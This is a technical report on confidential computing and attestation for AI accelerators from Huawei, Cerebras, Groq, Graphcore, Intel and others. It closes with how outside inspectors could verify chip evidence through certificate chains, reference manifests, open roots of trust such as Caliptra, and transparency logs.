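Security for links between accelerators is at a similar stage. Huawei proposes Unisec, a system in which only chips that have passed measurement can join a group and share its keys. It also intends to build encryption and device identity into UnifiedBus, its own link for large clusters. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* reports that every Huawei AI processor from the Ascend 950 onwards relies on UnifiedBus, and that the Ascend 960 is due in late 2027. It is not documented whether the 950's links already have the encryption.

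### GuardAIn: trusting the accelerator and nothing else

CoDA trusts the host's CPU and requires nothing of the accelerator. Researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory have instead produced two designs that trust only the accelerator and assume that an attacker controls the entire host, including the operating system and the Ascend driver. The first, Ascend-CC, appeared in July 2024. GuardAIn, a closely related design with a full prototype, followed at a major security conference in 2025.

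In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues consider three parties who distrust one another: a model owner who wants to keep its weights secret, a data owner who wants to keep its requests secret, and a cloud provider who owns the machine. The difficulty is that the host normally decides where everything goes in the accelerator's memory, copies the data in, and lists the tasks to perform. GuardAIn leaves the host in this role but prevents the host from misusing it.

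#### A separate key for each owner

Each owner first agrees on a secret key with the accelerator, using a method called Diffie–Hellman that works even though the host carries all the messages. With toy numbers, both sides publicly agree to use powers of 5 and keep the remainder after dividing by 23. The accelerator picks the secret 7 and sends 5^7, which leaves 17. The model owner picks 3 and sends 5^3, which leaves 10. The accelerator then computes 10^7 and the model owner 17^3, and both arrive at 14. The host has seen 17 and 10 but neither secret. (With numbers this small it could try every possibility, but with real ones it can't.)

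The data owner does the same and gets a different key. The model owner can't read the requests, the data owner can't read the weights, and the host has access only to encrypted versions of both.

The host could still impersonate the accelerator, so the accelerator has to prove its identity during the exchange. Its manufacturer burns a root key into the fuses, and the chip derives the keys for each session from that root key and the measurement of its firmware. It also sends the signed firmware version. The cloud provider may be able to load an older signed version, but if the owners know which version to expect, they can see this and refuse to continue.

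Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud provider supplies the certificate system that lets the owners recognize a genuine accelerator. But the design is meant to guard against the cloud provider, which could vouch for a fake chip if it could issue certificates on its own authority. The scheme therefore needs certificates that trace back to the manufacturer.

#### Taking the memory away from the host

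The accelerator can only compute on decrypted data, and the host can normally read all of the accelerator's memory. GuardAIn therefore lets the host load encrypted data into the memory, then blocks the host's access to that memory until the work is finished.

Suppose the encrypted weights are at addresses 100 to 199, a request is at 200 to 209, and the answer will go to 300 to 309. When the host gives the command to run the model, the accelerator's task scheduler has the memory manager delete the entries that let the host reach these addresses. Decryption starts only after the memory manager confirms the deletion. If the host interrupts the process, the confirmation never arrives and the data stays encrypted. After the run, the accelerator encrypts the answer with the data owner's key, overwrites the request with zeros, and gives the host access to the request and answer addresses again.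 The host can't reach the weights until the session ends.

A host could also declare at the outset that the output belongs at addresses 100 to 109, where part of the weights is stored. The accelerator would then return those weights as output. To prevent this, the memory manager keeps a list of every area in use and rejects any request that overlaps one. The accelerator also blocks all debugging commands, since many of them are designed to inspect its memory.

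#### Checking every task

Locked memory doesn't help if the host can add an extra task, such as one that copies the weights into the answer. GuardAIn defends against this with task attestation, which relies on message authentication codes, short tags that only someone with the right key can compute. For example, a tiny model might have three steps, each with its own small program: copy two tables of numbers in, multiply them, and copy the result out.

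1. The model owner computes a tag for each program, and then one combined tag for the three in order. It gives the combined tag to the data owner.
2. The host loads the encrypted programs at addresses 10, 20 and 30, and tells the data owner where they are.
3. The data owner uses its own key to tag the list of addresses and the model owner's combined tag, and returns both results to the host.
4. The host gives the command to run. The accelerator locks the memory, including the queue of tasks, so the host can no longer change it. It reads the addresses in the queue and checks them against the data owner's tag.
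5. The accelerator decrypts each program, checks its tag, and recomputes the combined tag. It decrypts the weights only if everything matches.

If the host adds a fourth task at address 40, the list becomes 10, 20, 30, 40 and step 4 fails. If it keeps the same addresses but puts a different program at address 20, step 5 fails. The host can still see how many layers the model has and how they connect, because its software needs this information to prepare the tasks.

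The accelerator itself checks the tasks against tags from the two owners. "Attestation" is a slightly misleading word for this, because no outside verifier receives a signed account of what ran. Using this mechanism to report a chip's use would take further work.

### What the prototype achieved

Dhar and colleagues built GuardAIn on the Ascend 910A without changing the chip, which has 32 cores for neural-network arithmetic and four general-purpose cores. GuardAIn uses the general-purpose cores for encryption. Its changes to the firmware, the driver and the software that prepares tasks total about 2,000 lines of code. The researchers then compared normal and protected runs.

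| Test | Extra time with GuardAIn |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), input of 50 tokens | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo, input of 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Llama 2, Llama 3 and CodeLlama (7 to 13 billion parameters) | Generally below 0.1% |
| Training nanoGPT, a language model with 162 million parameters | 0.16% |
| Training ResNet-152, an image model | 0.0003% |

The relative slowdown shrinks as models and inputs grow, because encryption time grows in proportion to input length while the model's computation grows faster. The models' accuracy did not change.

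GuardAIn makes loading a model slower. For GPT-Neo, it added about 0.17 seconds, or 50% to 71% of the normal loading time. Locking the memory for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters took about 7 seconds when the accelerator handled it in 4-kilobyte blocks. With one-gigabyte blocks, each block took about 15 microseconds. The delay matters little for a cloud service, which loads a model once and then answers many requests.

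The more serious limit is scale, because the prototype protects only one accelerator working for one customer. The 910A has 32 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a model with 70 billion parameters. Several accelerators can each run their own copy of a small model, but splitting a large model among them means encrypting everything they exchange. The links between 910A chips carry 60 gigabytes per second, while the four general-purpose cores encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, and about 1.6 for larger pieces of data. A version for large models would therefore need dedicated encryption circuits.

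Dhar and colleagues also leave out attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but noted its "extensive firmware changes" in a closed system and that the code would not be public. This makes the experiment hard to repeat outside Huawei.

There is no public evidence that either research design has shipped. The NPU TEE in Huawei's white paper has the same aim as GuardAIn and may borrow from it. But Huawei mentions neither GuardAIn nor Ascend-CC there, and the extension component it describes has no obvious counterpart in the prototype. GuardAIn shows that an Ascend chip already on the market had the parts for confidential computing on a small scale. For that use, the 910A's readiness level is "needs firmware", and the manufacturer would have to sign the firmware.

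### Who holds the keys

In GuardAIn's design, the manufacturer burns in the root key and signs the firmware. Kunpeng has a root public key in its fuses for checking signatures. Huawei almost certainly holds Ascend's signing keys, though its white paper doesn't name the holder. In its cloud, Huawei also runs the certificate authorities for CPU enclave attestations, with a separate authority for each deployment.

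Huawei's position is therefore much like Amazon's, since one company can build the whole system, run it and sign the evidence. Huawei complains in the white paper that users of cloud AI have to trust their provider because they cannot verify its privacy promises. It proposes remote attestation as the solution, but a certificate backed only by Huawei gives little assurance to a verifier who doubts Huawei.

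Huawei plans to replace the single root of trust in its cloud with a distributed one, which would store measurements and pieces of the identity keys in several places so that no single failure compromises the whole system. Huawei describes this as protection against faults and break-ins, and it would presumably hold all the pieces itself. The same design could in principle let two governments, or a government and an international body, each hold a piece that the other needs.

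### Chinese cryptography and foreign verifiers

China's own cryptographic standards include SM2 for digital signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. They serve the same purposes as the elliptic-curve signatures, SHA-256 and AES that Western products use. Kunpeng has hardware to speed up the SM algorithms, including inside confidential virtual machines. Its management controller supports the Trusted Cryptography Module, China's counterpart to the Trusted Platform Module.

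Customers don't have to choose the Chinese versions. According to Huawei's *Importance and Value of Trusted Computing*, Kunpeng supports both the usual measured boot with a Trusted Platform Module and Trusted Computing 3.0, a Chinese approach in which a separate trusted component also supervises the computer while it runs. GuardAIn uses AES. Huawei does not document which algorithms Ascend uses to sign its own attestations.

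Foreign verifiers can easily check SM2 signatures in software, because the SM algorithms are public and included in international standards. Official rules are more of an obstacle. US federal agencies have to use algorithms approved by NIST, which has not approved the SM family, while Chinese rules steer important domestic systems towards SM algorithms. A chip could get around this by signing each report twice, once with SM2 and once with a NIST-approved algorithm, if its security processor supports both.

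The United States and China distrust each other's chips mainly because each worries that the other's government could influence the chipmaker, not because of the algorithms. The United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019 on national-security grounds, and many Western officials assume that a Chinese company could not refuse its government's demand for keys or doctored firmware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. From Beijing's point of view, Washington might be able to influence a chip whose root key belongs to an American company, and a domestic root of trust removes that risk.

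Both concerns are reasonable, but they lead to incompatible demands. Each government would like the keys to be in its own country, and neither would accept a treaty report backed only by the other's certificate. An international verifier checking Ascend chips would need assurance that Huawei had not kept copies of the chips' secrets or signed a second, dishonest version of the firmware. It would need the same assurance from Nvidia, Google or AMD. Huawei's public documents on Ascend give a verifier less to start from than Nvidia's do, because they include neither a root certificate for the accelerator nor a list of the measurements that genuine firmware should produce.

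## What is known about Cerebras, Groq and the smaller makers?

Huawei's researchers added protection to a chip that was already on the market, while the British company Graphcore worked with Microsoft to design it into the silicon. Graphcore and Microsoft published an unusually full account of how their design works. Much less is known about security in chips from Cerebras and Groq, though both companies are far more prominent today. Graphcore, Cerebras and Groq all put an unusually large amount of memory on the chip itself, which changes what an attacker can reach.

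### Memory on the chip

Most AI accelerators keep a model's weights in separate memory chips close to the processor. Cerebras, Groq and Graphcore rely mainly on SRAM, a faster but bulkier kind of memory on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate, and its current chip, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of SRAM. Groq's newest chip has 0.5 GB, and Graphcore's GC200 has about 0.9 GB.

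Data in on-chip memory is much harder to steal than data in an ordinary memory module. The advantage is smaller over a TPU or an AMD MI455X, whose memory is already inside the sealed package. Another benefit, described in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023), is that every memory access on Graphcore's chip takes the same time, so the chip doesn't need the caches and speculative execution that CPUs use to hide delays. Attackers have often used those features to infer secrets.

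The drawback is that a large model needs many chips. Nvidia tests Groq's latest hardware with Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 31 GB, which fits on one Cerebras wafer but needs at least 62 Groq chips. The model's intermediate results then travel between those chips, which exposes them on the links instead of in the memory. Cerebras avoids this for models of that size because they stay on the wafer, but a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 23 wafers.

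On-chip memory also doesn't protect a program or weights before they reach the chip. Groq (2024) describes in training workshop slides how a compiler turns a model into a program file, which software on the host CPU then loads into the chip over PCIe. An attacker who controls the host could copy the weights before they are loaded or substitute another program. Either the host must be trustworthy, or the chip must decrypt and check what it receives. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* draws much the same distinction, between accelerators that natively support confidential computing and CPU enclaves that extend their protection to an accelerator.

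### Cerebras: job adverts and export licences

Some of the most direct evidence about Cerebras's hardware security comes from its job adverts. In a 2026 advert for a *Hardware / Low Level Security Engineer*, Cerebras seeks someone to "drive secure boot, measured boot, and attestation strategies" for both its wafer-scale systems and their hosts. In another, it seeks a senior engineer to design secure boot and a root of trust, and links the job to its next generation of systems. That engineer would also work with the manufacturing team, since chips usually get their secret keys in the factory.

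The adverts describe what Cerebras wants to build. They are consistent with the WSE-3 having no root of trust, or having a basic one that the company wants to improve, so it remains unclear whether the chip has an identity key or checks the signature on its firmware.

Whether these chips have security hardware matters more as they spread. In its prospectus of 13 May 2026, Cerebras says it runs its own cloud, installs systems on the premises of customers who worry about data security and sovereignty, and will soon offer its systems through AWS. As with TPUs, when a system is on a customer's premises, neither a developer whose model runs on it nor a government that wants to know what it is doing can rely on the maker's guards and administrators.

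The prospectus also shows that the US government has so far secured these chips through conditions on export licences. Cerebras needs a licence to send its systems to many countries. It has obtained licences to supply G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and MBZUAI, a university there that specializes in AI. The licences cover the CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4, which are complete systems built around Cerebras's wafers. They require Cerebras and its customer to accept "certain rigorous security and compliance obligations" to prevent diversion and abuse of the technology.

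Cerebras does not list these obligations in its warning to investors, but says that meeting them will take more investment in processes, technology and staff. If either company breaks the conditions, Cerebras could face fines or criminal penalties, and the government may revoke the licence even after Cerebras has built the systems.

The US government has set similar conditions for Nvidia's chips. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 says its chips will operate under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance framework it developed under US guidelines.

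These obligations fall on the companies that sell and run the chips. The unpublished terms might also include hardware requirements, but a government can enforce a good deal without them, through contracts, inspections and the threat of cutting off supply. A government that approves a system before it ships, as with the CS-4 licence, could in principle ask for a security feature while there is still time to build it into the silicon.

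The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, has since moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries, under a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that advanced chips still go only to approved entities. Cerebras published its prospectus two months before the rule, so the conditions it describes may have changed.

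### Groq's chips in Nvidia's racks

In December 2025, Groq announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff moved to Nvidia, but Groq remained an independent company and kept its cloud service. In August 2026, it joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme and said it would install Nvidia's new Groq 3 LPX racks, which are based on Groq's own design.

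Each of these racks contains 256 Groq 3 LPUs ("language processing units"), and they went into full production that month, according to NVIDIA (2026). ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia buys these chips from Groq and is still developing its own LPUs. The racks therefore combine Groq's chip with a rack design and other parts from Nvidia.

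Some of the parts around the LPUs have Nvidia's security hardware. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* describes a tray with sixteen LPUs, a host CPU, memory, and either a ConnectX-9 network card or a BlueField-4 networking processor. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-9 and the BlueField-3, the BlueField-4's predecessor, among the devices that can attest their own hardware and firmware. The document covers networking products, so the LPU's absence from the list is little evidence that it lacks attestation.

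Neither the launch announcement nor Nvidia's product page mentions secure boot, attestation or confidential computing for the LPU, so it is unclear whether the LPU itself can attest anything. The chip may have all three features, or Nvidia may be saving them for its own LPUs. A verifier can't assume that an LPU has a Hopper-style root of trust just because Nvidia sells the rack.

The uncertainty also affects Nvidia's GPUs, because the LPX rack works alongside a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which on its own forms a single protected domain. Nvidia says that when LPUs are used, the GPUs and LPUs jointly compute every layer of the model for every piece of text. A customer's data therefore crosses between the racks repeatedly. ServeTheHome describes another arrangement in which the racks exchange only draft text, but this can still reveal much of the answer. The LPUs connect to the GPUs through an FPGA,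 a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. If the protected domain included the LPUs, the FPGA's configuration would also have to be verified.

Not all data in an LPX rack stays in on-chip memory. The LPUs have 128 GB of SRAM between them, but the rack also has 12 TB of DDR5 for large models. DDR5 is much easier to tap than SRAM for an attacker with access to the rack, so it matters whether the rack encrypts the data stored there. Nvidia does not state on its product page whether it does.

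In a product brief for the GroqRack, an earlier-generation system, Groq (2024) promises "end-to-end on-chip protection", meaning error-correcting codes. The phrase can mislead because these codes repair bits that flip by accident, but do not hide data or stop someone from changing it on purpose.

Groq's design could make attestation more informative. The compiler decides in advance when each calculation happens and when data moves between chips, and the chip follows that schedule exactly. A hash of the compiled program would therefore cover almost everything the chip will do. On a GPU, the host keeps issuing commands during the run, so a hash of the starting program covers less. Vaswani and colleagues make this argument for Graphcore's chip, which also relies on a fixed schedule, and they added hardware to prove which program the chip had received.

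### Graphcore's ITX

Graphcore's GC200, an AI accelerator that the company calls an Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory. The design Graphcore sent to the factory in 2020 included IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), an experimental set of security features. Vaswani and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft or Graphcore, describe the GC200 with ITX as the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing.

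ITX is designed to protect against an attacker who controls all the software on the host and has physical access to the server. Nvidia's and AMD's designs rely on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, but ITX works with any CPU because its security doesn't depend on the CPU. GuardAIn, the Huawei research design, is similar in this respect.

#### The root of trust

The root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). When the CCU first powers on, it generates a secret with its own random number generator and blocks all later firmware from reading it. The manufacturer never sees the secret. The designers wanted the scheme to stay secure against an attacker inside the factory, but customers still have to trust the chip's designers and whoever issues the certificates.

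Under DICE, new firmware gives the device new keys, so the maker's old certificate no longer matches. Because only the device knows its secret, the maker can't calculate the new keys and certify them in advance.

Vaswani and colleagues use two keys so that a card doesn't have to go back to the factory after a firmware update. The card key depends only on the secret and stays the same for the card's lifetime, while the platform key also depends on the firmware. After an update, the card key signs a certificate for the new platform key, and the maker publishes a certificate that lists the old and new firmware hashes. A verifier can use the two certificates to trace the new key to the maker.

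#### Training on two hospitals' records

Suppose two hospitals want a developer to train a model on their combined records in a rented data centre. Each hospital wants to keep its patients' data hidden from the other hospital, the developer and the data centre's operator.

1. The developer compiles the training program and encrypts it. Each hospital encrypts its records with its own key. They upload everything to the host. If the hospitals don't trust the developer's compiled program, they can compile the same source code and check that they get an identical result.
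2. The host asks the CCU to start a protected job. The CCU switches the IPU into trusted mode, in which the host can no longer read the chip's memory or change its settings. It then wipes the memory and measures the settings.
3. The CCU signs an attestation report. The report covers the settings, a description of the job, the identities of the participants and a new public key.
4. The hospitals and the developer check the report. If they are satisfied, each sends its decryption key in a form that only the CCU can read. They can then go offline.
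5. The CCU puts the keys into encryption engines on the IPU and gives each core a small loading program. The cores fetch the training program from the host in blocks of up to 1 KB, and the engines decrypt and check each block as it enters the chip.
6. The IPU reads the records in the same way and trains the model. It encrypts the result for the recipients named in the job description. The only way out of trusted mode is a reset that erases the keys and the memory.

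The host still delivers every block, so it could send them out of order. If it sends blocks 1, 3 and 2 of the program, the engines accept all three because they are genuine. But each block carries its own number, and the loading program raises an alarm when it receives block 3 in place of block 2. The host can stop the job this way, but it can't get the chip to run a reordered program.

ITX has four encryption engines, which GuardAIn lacks. Each can process 16 GB per second, and there are two for each direction, enough to keep up with the PCIe link. GuardAIn's general-purpose cores were much slower. The ITX circuits take up less than 1% of the GC200's area, and Graphcore did not have to change the cores or their memory, so including such circuits in a new chip takes little extra silicon.

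#### How much it slowed the chip down

Vaswani and colleagues trained three image-recognition models, each with and without protection, on a development board.

| Model | Images per second, unprotected | Images per second, with ITX | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (smallest) | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% |
| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% |
| ResNet-110 (largest) | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% |

The headline figure of less than 5% therefore applies only to the largest model. Starting and ending the protected job took almost all the extra time, and encryption during the run took only 4% of it. For ResNet-110, protection added 34 seconds to a run of about 18 minutes, a delay that would hardly matter in a training run lasting weeks.

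In the researchers' tests, training with ITX was 13 to 17 times faster than training in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server CPU. Most of this advantage comes from using an accelerator, since the IPU was 12 to 20 times faster than the CPU without any protection.

In the test, the software supported only one IPU, the early board ran it at reduced speed, and the training images measured only 32 by 32 pixels. ITX in the GC200 does not encrypt the links between IPUs, so a large model spread over many of them would expose its intermediate results. The prototype also left out one planned check, in which the chip hashes the whole decrypted program and compares the hash with the job description.

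Like Google's Titan, the CCU is a separate chip, so someone with access to the board could tamper with its connection to the IPU. Vaswani and colleagues propose moving the root of trust onto the chip in a later IPU and adding encryption engines for the links.

#### What became of ITX

In 2023, Vaswani and colleagues described a board that was still not for sale, and said that significant work remained before production. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought Graphcore in 2024. It is unclear whether any product ever included ITX.

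The GC200s that Graphcore sold presumably still contain the encryption engines and the trusted mode, because they are part of the silicon. An owner would need a board with a CCU to use them, and Graphcore would have to finish the software. The readiness level for confidential computing on a single GC200 is therefore "needs a host or board change". Protecting a group of GC200s would need new silicon, unless the software encrypted the traffic between them in some other way.

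### Microsoft, Intel, Meta and Qualcomm

Four larger companies also make accelerators that compete with Nvidia's. Microsoft and Meta use theirs mainly in their own data centres, while Intel and Qualcomm sell to other operators. The table gives a starting point for each company and doesn't cover all of its accelerators' security features.

| Accelerator | Status | Evidence on security |
|---|---|---|
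| Microsoft Maia | Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026 | Microsoft mentions security functions in the chip and the rack. It described encrypted network links for the earlier Maia 100. |
| Intel Gaudi | Gaudi 3 has been on sale since 2024 | The open-source Linux driver can request signed boot measurements. |
| Meta MTIA | Several generations, for Meta's own use | Unclear. Meta's confidential AI service for WhatsApp uses Nvidia GPUs. |
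| Qualcomm AI200 and AI250 | Qualcomm planned them for 2026 and 2027 | Qualcomm promised confidential computing when it announced them in October 2025. |

Microsoft co-founded the Caliptra project, but that alone doesn't show that Maia contains a Caliptra root of trust. Qualcomm's promise of "confidential computing" is also hard to assess, because the term could mean protection inside the accelerator or only in the host CPU, as it did for AMD's MI350P.

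Of the four, Gaudi has the most concrete evidence. Its Linux driver lets host software send the accelerator a nonce, and the firmware can return its boot register values, a signature over them, and a certificate for the signing key. The accelerator itself therefore supplies the basic elements of attestation. The driver code does not show who issued the certificate, which Gaudi models have the feature enabled, or where a customer would find the values that genuine firmware should produce.

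## Can an outsider check the evidence these chips produce?

A signed report like Gaudi's is of little use to a stranger who doesn't know whose certificate to trust or which values to expect. An outside verifier, such as an inspector who works for neither the maker nor the operator, needs four things:

- a chain of certificates from the chip's key to a root certificate that the maker has published, to show that the key belongs to a genuine chip;
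- reference values, the measurements that good firmware should produce;
- a documented format for the evidence, so that the verifier's own software can read it;
- a way to question the chip and get an answer even if the operator would rather not allow it.

Nvidia supplies the first three for its GPUs. No maker is known to supply the fourth.

| Accelerator | Certificate chain | Reference values | Evidence format |
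|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Public | Public | Documented |
| Google TPU | Google holds the host's keys in its own database. Chip certificate not documented. | Internal to Google | Ironwood supports SPDM. Contents not documented. |
| Amazon Trainium | Public for the server, not documented for the chip | Customers calculate their own for their software. None documented for the chip. | Documented for the server only |
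| AMD Instinct | Public for the EPYC host, not documented for the accelerator | Public for the EPYC host, not documented for the accelerator | SPDM on the MI455X |
| Huawei Ascend | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Intel Gaudi | The chip returns a certificate, issuer unclear | Not documented | Visible in the open-source driver |
| Cerebras and Groq | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

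Closing many of these gaps may require no engineering. If the MI455X works as AMD describes, AMD could make its reports far more useful by publishing a root certificate and a list of hashes. Trainium's gaps are harder to close because nobody outside Amazon knows whether the chip has a key to certify.

### Who does the checking

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, sets out a standard vocabulary for attestation in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The attester is the device that produces evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the verdict. The verifier depends on an endorser, who vouches for the device, and on a reference value provider, who supplies the expected measurements.

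One company can fill several of these roles, and the makers differ considerably in how many they keep. In Private AI Compute, Google fills every role except relying party, which is the user's phone. With EC2 instance attestation, AWS endorses the server, but the customer supplies the reference values and can also run the verifier. Customers can also check an Nvidia GPU with their own software, though Nvidia is still both endorser and reference value provider. AMD's design for confidential virtual machines lets the customer's machine verify the accelerator or leave that to an outside service. Huawei controls the certificate authorities in its own cloud.

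An inspector would want to act as the verifier, not just as a relying party that receives the maker's verdict. An informal IETF wiki page describes Veraison, an open-source verifier into which makers can load certificates and reference values. A regulator could run its own copy, but it would have no such data to load for most of the accelerators in the table.

### Signed lists of good firmware

An inspector needs the expected hashes to compare with the chip's evidence. The maker usually has to supply them in a signed reference manifest, because nobody can guess a 512-bit hash. An awkward evidence format is a smaller problem, because a programmer can write a translator for it.

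Nvidia has a web service where anyone can download the manifest for a given firmware or driver release. Another IETF wiki page explains the manifest for the ConnectX-7, an Nvidia network card. The manifest contains five values: a short version field and four 512-bit hashes. Even in this well-documented case, Nvidia had not explained the first value, so the page bases its interpretation on the documentation of a different Nvidia product.

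For EPYC CPUs, AMD instead issues a certificate for each combination of one physical CPU and one set of firmware versions, according to the IETF page on the service. The certificate lists the security patch level of each firmware component, and the verifier compares those levels with the CPU's report. If the certificate gives level 8 for a component and the report gives 7, something is wrong. Anyone who knows the CPU's hardware ID can download its certificate without asking the server's owner.

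AMD does not appear to offer either kind of service for Instinct, though it has done much of the work for another product, the Alveo MA35D video-processing card. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* documents the card's measurements and shows how to put the expected values into a signed manifest.

Every maker's service has its own interface and data format, so a verifier who deals with five makers may need five sets of software. Engineers at the IETF are working on common formats:

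- The Entity Attestation Token carries signed claims about a device, either as readable text or in a compact binary form. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, set out the standard.
- CoRIM is a format for reference manifests. It is still a draft, and the version by Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, runs to 147 pages. Nvidia already used an early version for the ConnectX-7.
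- IETF's *CoSERV* (2025) proposes a common way to request certificates and reference values from any maker.

### Reaching the chip without the operator's leave

An SPDM request reaches an accelerator through the host or the board's management controller, and the operator controls both. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, has published a scheme in which a server, its management controller or a trusted outside service can check every device in the server. The outside service could belong to a regulator, but its requests would still travel over the operator's network.

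The operator can't forge a response, because the signature covers the verifier's nonce, but it can discard the verifier's request. With Trainium, the tenant can also refuse to provide evidence, since only software inside the instance can request the signed document.

If a chip doesn't answer, the cause might be cheating or a loose cable. A rule could make the operator responsible for answering within, say, a day, but that works only for chips the inspector already knows about. AMD's service for EPYC can't list the CPUs that exist, so the inspector needs to get each hardware ID from somewhere else, such as sales records or a site visit.

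A newer scheme might make repeat checks easier. CHIPS Alliance (2026), the open-hardware group that hosts Caliptra, describes a specification by Google and AMD engineers that lets data-centre operators or tenants issue their own identity certificate to a device. The device creates a new key pair and uses its existing identity to prove that it holds the keys. The operator or tenant then certifies the new public key. An inspector could presumably do the same during a visit and use that certificate to recognize the chip later, but the first enrolment would still depend on the maker's certificate. The scheme currently runs on SPDM's vendor-defined messages, and its backers expect it to be included in SPDM 1.5.

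### Caliptra, a root of trust that outsiders can read

A verifier can use certificates and reference values to check which firmware a chip reported, but not whether the root of trust measured it properly. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust that Google lists as part of Titanium, is meant to help. The project, which Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded in 2022, publishes its circuit design, boot code, firmware and test results. The complete block is a tiny part of a large accelerator. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's engineering blog, gives its size as 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key storage.

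The newest version listed in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* is 2.1, released in October 2025. Version 2.0 added firmware signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, and 2.1 added key management for encrypted storage drives. The programme for an October 2026 conference included talks on version 2.2, which adds a USB connection for loading firmware at start-up, but it is unclear whether 2.2 is finished.

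No maker appears to have named a shipping accelerator model that contains Caliptra. Google comes closest by listing TPUs among the chips Caliptra helps secure, but it doesn't say which generation.

If a chip did contain Caliptra, an outsider could read in the published design how it derives its keys and what it measures. They would still have to trust that the factory built that design. CHIPS Alliance intends makers to adopt the code unmodified, but its specification doesn't cover how they build it into their chips. A maker could leave the Caliptra block unchanged and add a hidden way to bypass it. The accelerator's main firmware, which does far more than the root of trust, could also remain closed.

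### Paying someone else to read the firmware

Under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme, a maker of closed firmware shows its source code to an approved security firm, which reviews the code and signs a short report that includes the firmware's hash. If a chip later reports the same hash, the verifier knows that someone outside the company has reviewed that exact version.

The maker pays for the review, and reviewers can miss things. Any update also changes the hash, so the review soon goes out of date. Still, a second company has publicly vouched for the firmware, which is not true of most accelerators in the table.

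Bryankel mentions S.A.F.E. reviews of Caliptra. PUFsecurity (2026) advertises an approval for PUFrt, a root-of-trust component for other companies' chips. A verifier can learn little from either about the finished accelerator that contains the component. It is unclear whether any firm has reviewed the firmware of Instinct, Trainium or the TPU under S.A.F.E.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list to which a maker can add firmware hashes but from which it can't quietly remove them. Suppose a log contains the hashes 41, 07, 63 and 12. With the toy hash from earlier (write two numbers side by side and keep the remainder after dividing by 97), 41 and 07 give 33, while 63 and 12 give 07. Hashing 33 and 07 together gives 09, the log's published summary of the whole list.

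To prove that 63 is on the list, the log only has to supply 12 and 33. Anyone can combine these with 63 to recalculate the summary, 09. In a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes. If the maker later changes the first entry from 41 to 08, the summary becomes 03, and anyone who kept the old summary will notice the change.

The maker could still show one list to the inspector and another to everyone else. Independent witnesses make this difficult by signing each new summary only if it extends the list they signed before. *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) gives the internet company Cloudflare as an example of a witness.

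The log makes it hard to give one target a secret firmware version, although a hash doesn't show what closed firmware does. Suppose a government orders a maker to sign firmware that under-reports one customer's use. If verifiers accept only firmware in the log, the maker must either list the special version publicly or have it fail the check. An outsider might notice the extra entry and ask what it is for. Anyone who obtains a copy of the firmware, perhaps years later, can match it to its entry and reverse-engineer it.

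This protection works only if attestation connects a running machine to an entry in the log, and outsiders could not yet confirm that connection for Private AI Compute in autumn 2025. NCC Group's review for Google also found that Google's instructions for auditors didn't explain how to confirm that a signing key was the right one, so a forger's key would have passed. It was unclear whether the log covered all the configuration files that affect security, and the sample data did not include the check that entries appeared in a second, public log. Google said its method was still in development.

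### Google's proposal for rating openness

Laurie and colleagues, all at Google, want companies to publish signed claims about how far outsiders can check their systems. Their draft defines five levels.

| Level | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| 1 | The program's hash in a public log |
| 2 | The hash, and a copy of the program they can run and test |
| 3 | The complete source code |
| 4 | The source code, and a build process that reproduces the same program |
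| 5 | A machine-checked proof about the program or its cryptographic protocol |

A system's overall level is that of its weakest part. If the host's software reaches level 4 but the accelerator's firmware has only a hash in a log, the system counts as level 1. Private AI Compute's ledger would probably earn level 1 for the programs it lists. Companies rate themselves, and independent evaluators then check the ratings. The format also lets a company name a government policy, its jurisdiction, and how the system enforces the policy, so a chipmaker could use it to describe how it complies with a licensing rule.

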